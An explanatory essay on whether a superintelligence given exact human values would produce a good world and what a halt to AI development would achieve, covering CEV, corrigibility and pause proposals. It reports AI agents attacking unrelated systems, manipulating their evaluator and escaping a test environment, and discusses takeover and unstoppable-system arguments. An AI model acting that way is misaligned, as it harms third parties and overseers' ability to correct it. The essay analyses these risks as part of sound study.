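# Would a superintelligence with human values produce a good world, and what would a halt to AI development be for?

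## What is being claimed, and what is being objected to?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task, including mathematics, chemistry, strategy, persuasion and the design of further AI systems. Nobody has built one, but several companies expect to, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that AI is already passing human ability "in domain after domain".

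People have argued over two questions about superintelligence for years. The first is whether a good world would follow if the makers of a superintelligence gave it human values without error, or whether a great deal would still depend on whose values they were and who was in charge. The second is what a halt to AI development would be for. People who want a halt are repeatedly asked "pause and do what?", and they have given several quite different answers.

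### Alignment, and how fast things might go

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. This is hard because developers do not write a modern model's aims into it line by line. They train it by adjusting an enormous number of internal settings until its outputs score well, then have to judge, mostly from its behaviour, what it has learned to aim at. A model can score well for the wrong reasons. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* recounts an episode at OpenAI that Amodei uses as a warning. By this account, a group of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) went beyond their assigned tasks, attacked unrelated computer systems, and tried to manipulate the system assessing them.

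The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for philosophers and economists, uses "alignment" more broadly, to mean ensuring that AI systems act in accordance with human values and interests. It then raises the problem of what exactly they should be aligned with. A system that faithfully does what a dictator wants is aligned in the narrow sense, but few people would say that it serves human values. The narrow sense is useful because it separates whether the makers got what they intended from whether they intended something good.

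Developers who can align a system still have to decide what kind to build. They might build a value-aligned system, which pursues certain people's values as its own aims, or a corrigible one, which accepts correction, shutdown and changes to its aims from the people in charge of it. The persistent worry about a value-aligned system is lock-in, a state in which nobody can change the values or the power arrangements any more. The results of building a corrigible system depend heavily on who is in charge of it.

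In a rapid takeover, AI systems seize decisive power within days to a few years of matching humans, too fast for people to correct mistakes. The usual reason for expecting one is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. As AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, the research speeds up and produces systems that are better at research, so each cycle is shorter than the last. Scientific American reported Anthropic's own figure that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems, but writing code is different from deciding what to build. Anthropic also says that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

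Fast improvement would lead to a takeover only if the systems also had aims that conflict with ours and the means to act on them. Others expect a slower transition, with time to find and fix faults in one generation of systems before the next. If they are right, the values of the first very capable system matter much less, because they need not be final.

### The claim and the objection in their simplest form

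"If it wanted exactly what we want, the world would be good." The logic is plain. A superintelligence would be extraordinarily good at getting what it wants, so if it wanted what we want, we would get it. The claim rests on an assumption of exact specification, namely that the values in the system contain no error or omission relative to the values its makers intended. (The best-known proposal for what to specify, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, is that the system do what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together.)

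A doubter can accept all of that and still object to the word "we". Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI is the best answer to post-alignment problems*, describes problems he thinks advanced AI would leave us facing even after researchers had solved alignment. These "post-alignment problems" include misuse, AI-enabled coups, permanent mass unemployment, the treatment of animals and of AI systems themselves, and moral error. He thinks that leaving even one unsolved could make the future catastrophically bad.

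Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes a related worry from OpenAI, that even if it built perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Dickens fears, among other things, that the wrong people or the wrong values will win, while OpenAI's concern is that people will no longer make the decisions, which could trouble someone even in a world that was going well. People at Anthropic also seem divided on this. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, relays a colleague's report that some employees now think humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei has disputed the reporting and rejects the idea that people should surrender free will to AI.

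The other dispute begins with a challenge: "If you stop AI, what will you do with the time?" Some people who ask this want a plan and would support a halt if they heard a good one. Others mean that there is no plan, and that a halt would only postpone the danger while depriving people of AI's possible benefits. Supporters of slower development also care how the time is used. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei thinks a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use the time to strengthen their safeguards. Proposed uses of the time include alignment research, human enhancement (making people more intelligent to solve problems that present researchers cannot), institutional reform, and international plans that proceed in stages. Some people reply that a halt needs no plan if the alternative is a rapid takeover.

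### Where the two disputes meet

What a halt to AI development has to achieve depends on what one thinks a superintelligence with correct values would achieve. Suppose two ministers sign a treaty that bans training any model more capable than the present ones. Fifteen years later, researchers show convincingly that they can give a superintelligence any values they like without error. One minister believes that correct values are enough, so she thinks the treaty has served its purpose and votes to lift it. The other wants to know who will choose the values, whether later generations can revise them, and what would stop the system's operator from using it to stay in office. He votes to keep the treaty until somebody has answers, though he would struggle to say whose job it is to find them.

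The first minister can therefore answer "pause and do what?" fairly easily. She would fund alignment research and end the halt when it succeeded. The second minister has more to accomplish, and it is harder for her to explain how a halt would accomplish it.

Dickens thinks his longer list also makes a stronger case for halting, though this is less obvious. He argues that a global halt, though difficult, looks easier to bring about than solving so many separate problems in a short time. He does not claim to be sure that campaigning for a halt is the best use of anyone's effort. *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* gives a consideration on the other side: most people care little about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, so giving humans more time might not bring those problems any nearer to a solution, and an aligned superintelligence might do better than humans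 would.

Few people seem to have discussed the two disputes together. One commenter on Dickens's post was puzzled by how little overlap there is between people who talk about post-alignment problems and people who support a pause.

### Kinds of halt

A halt is a stop of any length to the development of more capable AI. A pause is a halt that its supporters intend to end. People have used "pause" to mean very different things.

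The best-known proposal for a brief pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human existence. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. The institute counts 31,810 signatures. The Decoder named Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories.

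The letter already said what the pause was for. During it, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. Six months is very little time for this programme, most of which depends on legislatures. The request was also narrow in scope because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it did not imply a ban on AI research in general or on the use of systems already on the market.

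A conditional pause lets developers continue until a danger sign appears, such as a model that crosses a capability threshold or deceives its testers. Amodei has suggested similar checkpoints, where a developer whose model reached a defined threshold would have to produce evidence of specific safety properties before taking it further or deploying it. Such a pause works only if somebody defines the sign, looks for it honestly, and stops when it appears. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a much looser trigger that an outsider would find far harder to check than a test result.

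An indefinite halt has no end date, though it may have conditions for ending. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 134,000 signatures, asks for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. These conditions determine when development may resume, whereas the condition in a conditional pause determines when it stops. Requiring scientific consensus would satisfy the first of the two ministers. Requiring public support would only partly satisfy her colleague, because the public could back a superintelligence without having settled whose values it should have.

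People also disagree about when to pause. *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* describes the option of developing human-level AI, using its help on the world's major problems, and perhaps pausing then, before developing superintelligence.

### From the 2023 letter to the end of 2026

The large laboratories did not stop in 2023. That September the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, held a debate on whether to pause AI, and much of the surrounding argument was about what "pause" meant. Some took it to mean stopping until governments had rules in place. Others thought the most committed advocates wanted a complete ban on frontier research until researchers had fully solved alignment, even if that took centuries.

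In 2026, calls to slow down came from inside the laboratories. Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or even pausing development. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models the same month, after an agent escaped its test environment. On 30 November, Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that laboratories kept to it.

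None of this is a general halt, and Amodei does not want one. In the November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices and slow down enough to do so. He is the most prominent of those who hope for a slower transition that people can correct as they go, though perhaps more because he thinks people can bring it about than because he predicts it. His case for slowing down begins with how fast AI has been advancing since the summer.

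People who expect a rapid takeover, or think one is likely enough to plan for, want much more. Eli Lifland (2026) replied to Amodei the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown, which they expect would have to last many years.

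A third camp thinks a halt would do more harm than good. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than taking even a moderate existential risk, and that a pause now would probably lead to a long decline in investment from which the field might not easily recover. A commenter on Dickens's post takes a similar position for a different reason, believing that humanity is heading for extinction from causes other than AI and needs new technology to survive.

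## What would it mean to specify human values exactly?

The two ministers disagreed about what a superintelligence with correct values would achieve, but both assumed that "correct" had a clear meaning. Values can only be wrong relative to some standard. People who talk about giving an AI human values have meant at least four things: that it should follow instructions literally, satisfy the preferences people have now, satisfy the preferences they would have after reflection, or do what is good regardless of what anyone prefers.

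These can lead a system to do very different things. A pig farmer who is sick of emails about the smell might tell a very capable AI system to stop the complaints. If the system follows his words to the letter, it might delete the emails before he sees them. He actually wants his neighbours to have nothing to complain about while he keeps four thousand pigs in sheds, so a system that served his present preferences would install air filters. But if he spent a year learning what pigs can feel, and admitted to himself that he had avoided the subject because of his mortgage, he might prefer to keep forty pigs in a field. A system aimed at his preferences after reflection would then help him do that. It may also be wrong to raise pigs for slaughter at all, even if the farmer and everyone else would remain comfortable with it after any amount of reflection. In that case, a system aimed at what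 is good would close the farm.

None of these systems has malfunctioned, but the farmer would be very angry with at least two of them. Assuming that human values are specified exactly therefore means very little until somebody says what counts as human values. People who think correct values would be enough mostly seem to mean preferences after reflection, because the other options have clear problems. Instructions leave out almost everything the speaker takes for granted. Present preferences include grudges and factual mistakes. And nobody can build a machine to pursue what is good regardless of preferences without knowing what that is, or at least how the machine could find out.

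### Why not write a list?

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that the simplest way to specify what is good, writing it down, would fail even if a machine understood the list perfectly. Let U(x) stand for how good an outcome x is by a person's own standards, and suppose it is the sum U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) and so on, with one term for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. A programmer who gives an AI ten commandments supplies, at best, rough copies of ten of these terms, V₁(x) to V₁₀(x). Each copy will differ a little from the original, but the larger problem is that the AI will give no weight to U₁₁(x) or any later term. It might, for example, take away people's liberty to keep them safe, because the programmer left liberty off the list.

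Yudkowsky admits that human minds do not really run on functions like U, so the notation slightly misrepresents them. But longer lists of values do not seem to avoid the problem. The philosopher William Frankena listed more than 25 things that are good in themselves, starting with life, consciousness and activity. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about alignment, cites this list and says it is certainly incomplete.

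The basic idea of Yudkowsky's alternative, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is to have the AI work out the values from the people who hold them. Tarleton (2010), a restatement also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes this as building a system to discover what goals we would want it to have upon reflection.

### From two boxes to all of humanity

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that he knows is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would obey him without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's decision, and says that Fred's volition is for box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was.

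Here, a single fact is enough to get from Fred's decision to his volition. Yudkowsky then gives a much harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a superintelligence to look like. Before he could answer, Fred would need years of education and new skills, and he would have to face moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. He would probably write different code depending on how his life went. Some of his present wishes are still relevant. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with them.

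A CEV system would model the mind of every living person in as much detail as it needed, and predict how each person's wishes would change under certain improvements. The Arbital account groups these improvements into three kinds. The first is more knowledge, as in the case of the boxes. The second is considering more arguments. For example, someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. The third is more self-knowledge and self-control. Arbital's example is a man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, thinks he does it out of kindness, and would change his mind if he saw how bitter he is towards people who wear them.

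In a darker case from the 2004 paper, Fred decides to kill Steve, explaining that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. Inspecting Fred's mind shows that his real motive is hatred, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing, hopes to become a person who hates nobody, and would be horrified by his plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. He also wants the model to include how people influence one another, because what someone would want after making every decision alone in a padded cell is a poor guide to what they would want after growing up among others.

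Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong in the prediction:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At a short distance Fred would readily agree once somebody told him. At a medium distance he would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. A man who would refuse a banana if he got one tomorrow, and complain if he did not, has a muddled wish about bananas.
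- Spread is unpredictability. If the best anyone can say is that he has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition on that point is spread out.

The system then looks for wishes on which people's volitions cohere, and acts only on those. In Arbital's illustration, nearly everybody would still object to a machine turning them into paperclips after any amount of further thought, but they might never agree about the best pizza toppings. A CEV system would protect them from the machine and leave the pizza alone. (Whether people would agree on much beyond this is a separate and harder question.)

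Coherence depends on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted the system to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we could not understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If muddle and spread grew too large, the system would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

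### What Yudkowsky has said about CEV since

Two days after writing the paper, he added a passage saying that he had confused a way of asking humanity what it wants with a pleasant place for humanity to live. CEV was meant to be a way of asking. He called it an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that could rewrite itself or give way to something different if people's extrapolated wishes favoured that. He now worried that his rules about how much agreement the system needed would make the procedure too hard to improve, and he moved them out of the core of the proposal. He also warned that he might scrap the whole proposal in 2005.

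He kept CEV, but for a later stage. In the Arbital account, CEV is something to do with an extremely advanced AI if you are extremely confident that you can align it with a complicated target. The first such AI should carry out some limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger, and CEV might then be an aim that everyone on the project could accept for the second. One reason to wait is that a CEV system would have to act on its own with no natural end to its mission, which makes it harder to build safely. Another is that even a phrase like "know more" is hard to define without bringing in values.

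In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky went further, writing that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans" (people of ordinary intelligence), even if they had a long time to deliberate. He was responding to a problem that Thomas Cederborg had found in one way of combining people's wishes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested a "parliamentary model", in which representatives of different views bargain, so that a minority can spend its influence on what matters most to it. The representatives need some idea of what happens if they fail to agree. In the original version, each then has an equal chance of becoming dictator.

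Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to the other 99%, and an empty future is worth 0, then drawing a dictator at random is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. They would do slightly better to give the 1% every resource in the universe in return for a promise not to create hell. So a reasonable-looking bargaining rule could let the 1% take the entire future, even if the system understood correctly what everybody wanted. Yudkowsky accepted the point, and added that anyone who would not reliably notice it, potentially including himself, is not smart enough to implement CEV.

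### Exact relative to what?

The bargaining rule is one of many choices that someone has to make before a CEV system can start. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the programmers pick the first definition of volition. The system can replace that definition later, but it uses the first definition to choose the replacement. He thinks that different sensible starting definitions might all lead to the same final one, or might lead to different final ones, each of which would look best by its own standard. Even if the programmers hand the decision to humanity, they still have to decide how to hand it over.

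The order of the steps matters too. Suppose we want to know what a wiser Fred would want. We cannot use the wiser Fred's idea of wisdom to decide what would make him wiser, because we do not have a wiser Fred yet. We have to start from something else, such as what Fred would mean by "wise" if he knew more facts. We can then make him wiser in that sense, ask him again, and repeat. A different first step might produce a different Fred at the end. Similarly, the pig farmer might reach different conclusions depending on whether he first visited a slaughterhouse or studied the local economy.

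Somebody also has to decide when the system should stop extrapolating. If it stops early, it keeps errors that another week of thought would have removed. If it continues long enough, it may end up serving a being whose wishes the farmer could not understand, let alone endorse. Yudkowsky would accept a rule that tells the system to extrapolate until people's medium-distance wishes cohere, to try another order of steps if they never do, and to give up if that also fails. This is sensible, but it makes the stopping point depend partly on where agreement happens to appear.

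The system also needs to distinguish arguments that should change someone's mind from influences that would change it but shouldn't. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a pattern of rotating spirals that effectively hacks a human brain. Everyone would want to exclude the spirals, but it is much less clear what to do about a moving speech, a religious experience, or ten years with very persuasive friends.

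Let E(m, p) be the wishes that a procedure p produces when it starts from a mind m. A system whose values match E(m, p) is exact relative to p, but it is in error relative to any other reasonable procedure q that produces different wishes from the same mind. The phrase "our true values" suggests some E(m) that doesn't depend on a procedure, and nobody has said what that would be.

This problem also arises outside reflection, with everyday preferences. Arbital gives the example of a man who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. People in experiments sometimes have circular preferences like these, which give a system no single ranking to copy. The system could offer him all three at once and see which he takes, measure which he enjoys most, or explain that his preferences are circular and ask what he would like done about it. These all seem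 like fair ways to help, but they might lead the system to give him different pizzas.

Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the outcome before the system acts and answer only yes or no. But the Judge would have only present values to go by. If the ancient Greeks had built a CEV system and looked at what it planned, they might have seen a future without glorious deaths in battle and switched the system off in horror. If they had refused to look and their code had a fault, the system might have turned their world into paperclips.

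Some philosophers will say that there is a right answer, namely what is really good, and that the best procedure is whichever one finds it. In his moral theory, Yudkowsky tries to allow for a right answer using only people's minds and logic. Arbital compares this to counting apples on a table. There is a fact about how many there are, even though no tiny label on them reads "six". You can miscount them, and a pill that makes you see seven will not add an apple. Similarly, on this theory, a person who asks what is right is asking for the result of extrapolating his own mind. He can be wrong about that result, and a pill that made him want to murder children would not make murder right.

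If this is correct, reflection and goodness are the same target. The farmer may be mistaken about pigs today, but he cannot be mistaken once the extrapolation is complete. If everyone's extrapolated wishes favoured pig farming, there would be no further standard by which they were all wrong. But the comparison with apples fails in one important respect, because everyone who can count agrees on how to do it, while people disagree about how to extrapolate a person.

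Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the broader view that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value, which had been more or less his best guess about ethics. He worries that the view may be circular, that it may give no definite answer, and that it encourages a kind of passivity, in which people wait to discover their values when they should be deciding what to value. He concludes that, without some strong factual assumptions, idealization cannot supply the authoritative standard people want from it.

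One such assumption would be that most reasonable procedures give nearly the same answer. If they do, the choice between them hardly matters and "exact" is a harmless simplification. If they don't, Yudkowsky says he would still accept any of several endpoints so long as it was a nice place to live. That is reasonable, but it settles for a good enough answer instead of an exact one, and somebody has to judge which endpoints are nice.

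### Have language models made specification easy?

This may seem outdated to anyone who has used a modern chatbot. People who worried about AI used to illustrate the danger with machines that took instructions too literally. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a person whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. Language models seldom make mistakes like that. If someone asks one how to rescue his mother, it suggests ways to get her out alive, even if he didn't specify that she should survive.

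Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make people more optimistic, especially those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that had published Yudkowsky's paper under its earlier name. He said that MIRI had described two difficulties. Developers would need an explicit function that could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person can, and they would also need to make an AI care about maximizing it. He thought GPT-4 was well on the way to overcoming the first difficulty. Readers often misunderstood him as saying that MIRI had expected advanced AI to be unable to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cared about them.

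The word "explicit" matters because an AI that privately understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, and its understanding would then be no use to its makers. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers when people ask it whether an outcome is good, and Barnett expected its successors to be good enough for developers to use in place of human judgement.

He has a fairly good case on the history. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares said the scene was pretty realistic as fictional depictions of AI go, and explained that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect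 AI to become so good at language so early.

The reply from MIRI's side is that an AI can know what people value without pursuing it, and that getting it to pursue those values was always the hard part. Soares says that most of the alignment problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen aim at all, and that choosing the aim is a much smaller part. On this view the complexity of human values still matters, because a complicated aim is harder to get into an AI's preferences intact. An accurate description of the aim elsewhere in the system doesn't make the AI prefer it, just as a con man may understand kindness very well without being kind.

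Barnett can answer that a good description is still worth having, because developers can now write a short instruction to consult a language model instead of writing out everything humans care about. A language model can work inside the system that makes the decisions, with access to everything relevant to them, whereas a person is slow and hears only a summary. So it is a little unfair to object that developers could always have asked a person, and that nobody thought this solved part of the alignment problem. A more serious difficulty is that a superintelligence searching for whatever outcome the language model rated highest might find one that the model had rated too highly, and ordinary moral questions do not test for this.

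The two sides are also partly talking about different targets. GPT-4's answers roughly reflect what people think now, and Barnett set the bar at about the level of an average human. He regards CEV as something to hope for in an ideal world, well beyond what humanity needs to survive. Yudkowsky agrees that survival requires less than exact human values. He has written that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he is talking about a goal as modest as getting a superintelligence not to kill everyone, rather than matching it to exact human values. Ordinary human judgement might be enough for survival if an AI actually acted on it. But for a superintelligence with exactly our values to produce a good world, those values would have to be right about cases that ordinary people have never considered or have got wrong.

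A year later Barnett put more weight on behaviour. He wrote that around 2015 people expected to give an AI a specific goal, which it would follow rigidly to disaster, whereas language models usually do what their users mean. This is better evidence than a model's answers to moral questions, because it concerns what models do. It also makes it harder to insist that models only predict what a helpful reply would look like and don't in any sense want to help. Nobody understands the inside of these models well enough to be sure that they only predict. For the same reason, nobody can be sure that their good behaviour in familiar situations comes from an aim that would still produce good behaviour in a system with far more power.

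The episode Amodei uses as a warning, in which OpenAI's agents attacked unrelated computer systems, is uncomfortable for Barnett. The agents could presumably have explained, if asked, why people object to such attacks. It is less clear which of Barnett's two difficulties was to blame. Perhaps the developers rewarded the wrong thing, and the agents chased a high score much as the broom filled the cauldron. Or perhaps the developers described what they wanted well, but the agents learned to aim at something else. In either case, a better description of human values would not have helped much unless somebody also knew how to make the agents act on it.

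## Why would a superintelligence with those values produce a good world?

Suppose somebody does work out how to make an AI system act on a good description of what a person wants. Many people think the hard part would then be over. Their argument fits into four lines:

1. The system has your values, as they would be after reflection.
2. It predicts and plans better than anyone.
3. Nothing can stop it.
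4. So the world will come out as you would most want.

In April 2026 a commenter on *Pausing AI is the best answer to post-alignment problems* made almost exactly this argument, going through the problems that Dickens thinks would remain after alignment. The commenter argued that if you care about animals or the welfare of AI systems, the system will care about them too, and will do whatever best serves them. If you dislike unemployment, people will have jobs, and if you would rather some people worked and others didn't, you will get that. Misuse and coups will not happen if you do not want them to. If you also dislike restricting people, the system will find an arrangement that leaves them as free as possible with as little harm as possible. Power is a slightly odd case because you effectively hold all of it at the start, but if that bothers you, the system will share it out however you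 think best.

The commenter called the step about animals "basically a tautology", and the same is true of the other steps. The commenter had defined an aligned system as one that does what a person wants in the fullest sense, including what they would want if they reflected and knew all the facts. By that definition, the system will solve any problem the person would want it to solve, if it can.

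Let A be the set of futures that the system can bring about, and let V(w) be how good a future w is by your values after reflection. The system picks the future w* in A with the highest V, so V(w*) ≥ V(w) for every other w in A. We can prove this without knowing anything about animals, jobs or coups.

This result is still useful, because someone sure of the premises, and sure that V was their own, would not need a separate plan for each item on Dickens's list. But it holds only for the person who supplied V. Suppose the pig farmer rates one possible future at 100 and another at 90, while his neighbour rates them at 0 and 95. A system with the farmer's values picks the first. Every line of the argument is still true for the farmer, even though his neighbour has lost everything she cared about so that he could have slightly more.

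The commenter accepts this, and thinks the remaining task is to get the right people into the room when someone switches the system on. The commenter compares this to getting your candidate elected president, but with far more at stake, does not think it would be easy, and has some sympathy for pausing AI until the right people are in place. Dickens replies that power-hungry people would win.

### Soares's estimates

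Nate Soares of MIRI expressed a similar view in 2022. He sorted possible futures into seven categories, from "strong utopia", which realizes at least 95% of the future's potential value, to "strong dystopia", which is about as bad as physics allows. He gave strong utopia a probability of essentially 100% if humanity solved all the problems involved in aiming a superintelligence at what we would ideally want.

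If people instead built a superintelligence without those values, he thought there was about a 90% chance of a universe with little or no conscious experience, and about a 10% chance of a future with some positive value. He warned that all his numbers were rough, unstable and not based on a quantitative model.

One reader complained that Soares was asking how likely a good outcome is, given a machine that creates good outcomes. The reply was that most people would agree about that case, and that it was mainly useful as a baseline for the others. This seems right. The 100% figure is hardly a forecast, because Soares's phrase "all of the problems" covers everything that could go wrong. People can reasonably think the 90% figure, which is a forecast, is much too high.

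He thinks that if humanity never built superintelligence, aliens or their AI systems would probably overpower us eventually, at odds of about 4 to 1. If they never did, he puts the odds for the six categories from strong utopia to "weak dystopia" at 10:50:2:5:5:1. That is about 14% for strong utopia and 68% for "weak utopia", a future at least as good as one full of flourishing civilizations of ordinary humans. So he is fairly optimistic about people, but he still thinks that giving up superintelligence forever would make the future orders of magnitude worse. This is partly because people can hold fewer than ten things in mind at once, while a superintelligence might attend to millions.

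*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organization Forethought, says that people who expect superintelligence often think outcomes are effectively all-or-nothing and depend on alignment. Soares's first two estimates are a very clear example of this view. Forethought disagrees with it and thinks people should also prepare for a wide range of other developments.

### Are the premises true?

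Under the second premise, the system predicts and plans better than anyone, but it may still not be good enough to produce a good world. The best chess player in the world cannot win from a hopeless position. Similarly, if A contains no very good futures, w* will not be very good either. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a philosophical book chapter, is sceptical about the step from better than anyone to good enough. It examines the argument that we should accept worse climate change for now to build a superintelligence that will fix it, and concludes that we lack sufficient reason to think we are close to a superintelligence that could solve major human problems.

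Soares's categories make this difficulty a little harder to see, because he measures each future against the best possible one. By his definition, a superintelligence that did as well as physics allowed would produce a strong utopia, even if physics did not allow very much. He clearly thinks physics allows a great deal, and he may well be right, but that is a separate belief about the universe, which does not follow from the superintelligence having the right values.

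The commenter on Dickens's post gives two reasons for the third premise, that nothing can stop the system. First, a corrigible system has to check with its owner before it acts, so it would lose a fight with a system that does not. Owners would therefore face pressure to replace their corrigible systems. Second, several superintelligences would probably end up as one. Either one gets far enough ahead to prevent the rest, or they are evenly matched and merge their aims in what the commenter calls a "value handshake".

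An agreement to merge would be a problem for the first premise, though. Suppose the farmer's system merges with a property developer's. Nothing can stop the merged system, but its values are no longer the farmer's, so the field may end up with twenty pigs and a car park instead of forty pigs. Many people would prefer this compromise to a war between the two systems, but the argument's conclusion was that the farmer would get the world he most wanted.

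The third premise, that nothing can stop the system, also applies to the farmer. If he decides in the second year that the system has misunderstood him, he cannot do anything about it. Someone certain of the first premise would not mind, because the farmer's complaint would have to be a mistake. But someone only fairly sure of it might want an off switch, and a working off switch would make the third premise false.

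The first premise depends on somebody choosing a way for people to reflect, and on the system doing the reflecting well. The commenter says that if there are facts about morality, a superintelligence will not get them wrong, because making correct inferences is its "whole schtick". Another commenter on Dickens's post doubts this, since a system could be superhuman in other fields and still be bad at philosophy. This doubt is plausible because developers can check a proof or a computer program and train a model on the result, but nobody has a list of correct answers to ethical questions.

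Even if a system with your values knew exactly what was right, it would do it only if those values required it. If the farmer understood after reflection that raising pigs for slaughter was wrong, but did not care, a system with his values would help him continue. The commenter could correctly say that nothing had gone wrong from the farmer's perspective, but the pigs would still be slaughtered.

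### Would people flourish in a world that something else ran?

Suppose all three premises hold and the farmer has his forty pigs. He gets up at five every morning to feed them, though he knows that if he stayed in bed, the system would feed them more punctually and with better food. He has everything he wanted, but he may start to wonder why he gets up.

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a similar problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His experience machine would give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, partly because we want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them.

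Nozick also imagined a less famous "result machine", which produces in the real world whatever results you would have produced yourself. A superintelligence with your values would be closer to this. The novel would really exist and people would read it, but you would not have written it. He found it disturbing that machines like these would live our lives for us.

Nick Bostrom, who suggested the parliament of moral views, wrote *Deep Utopia* (2024) about this problem. He thinks losing our jobs is only the shallow part, because much of what people do in their free time also serves a purpose that technology could serve instead. A woman who jogs to stay healthy has less reason to jog if a pill works just as well. A man who loves choosing presents for his wife may become discouraged if a machine knows her tastes better than he does. The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with the dangers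 of new technology, describes the question as whether people who are "deeply redundant" can find enduring meaning and purpose.

Bostrom is fairly hopeful that people can still live well when machines can do all their work. Pleasure needs no further purpose, and people can set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do. Some purposes also depend on who carries them out. If your daughter wants you at her wedding, a machine cannot go in your place.

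In a series of essays on what he called fun theory, finished in 2009, Yudkowsky also asked what would make a future worth living in. He was unhappy with the Culture, the civilization in Iain M. Banks's novels, where enormously intelligent and mostly kind machines do everything important and the humans amuse themselves. He thought the humans had lost control of their destiny. He would prefer a superintelligence to improve the rules people live under and let them make their own way, rather than choose how each of their lives turned out.

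The obvious reply to these worries is that a system with our values would share them. If the farmer would refuse the experience machine after reflection, the system would not put him in it. If he wants to be the only one who feeds his pigs, and wants it to matter when he forgets, the system can leave their care to him. Soares finds it quite plausible that an aligned superintelligence would set some guardrails and hand many of the choices about the future back to people.

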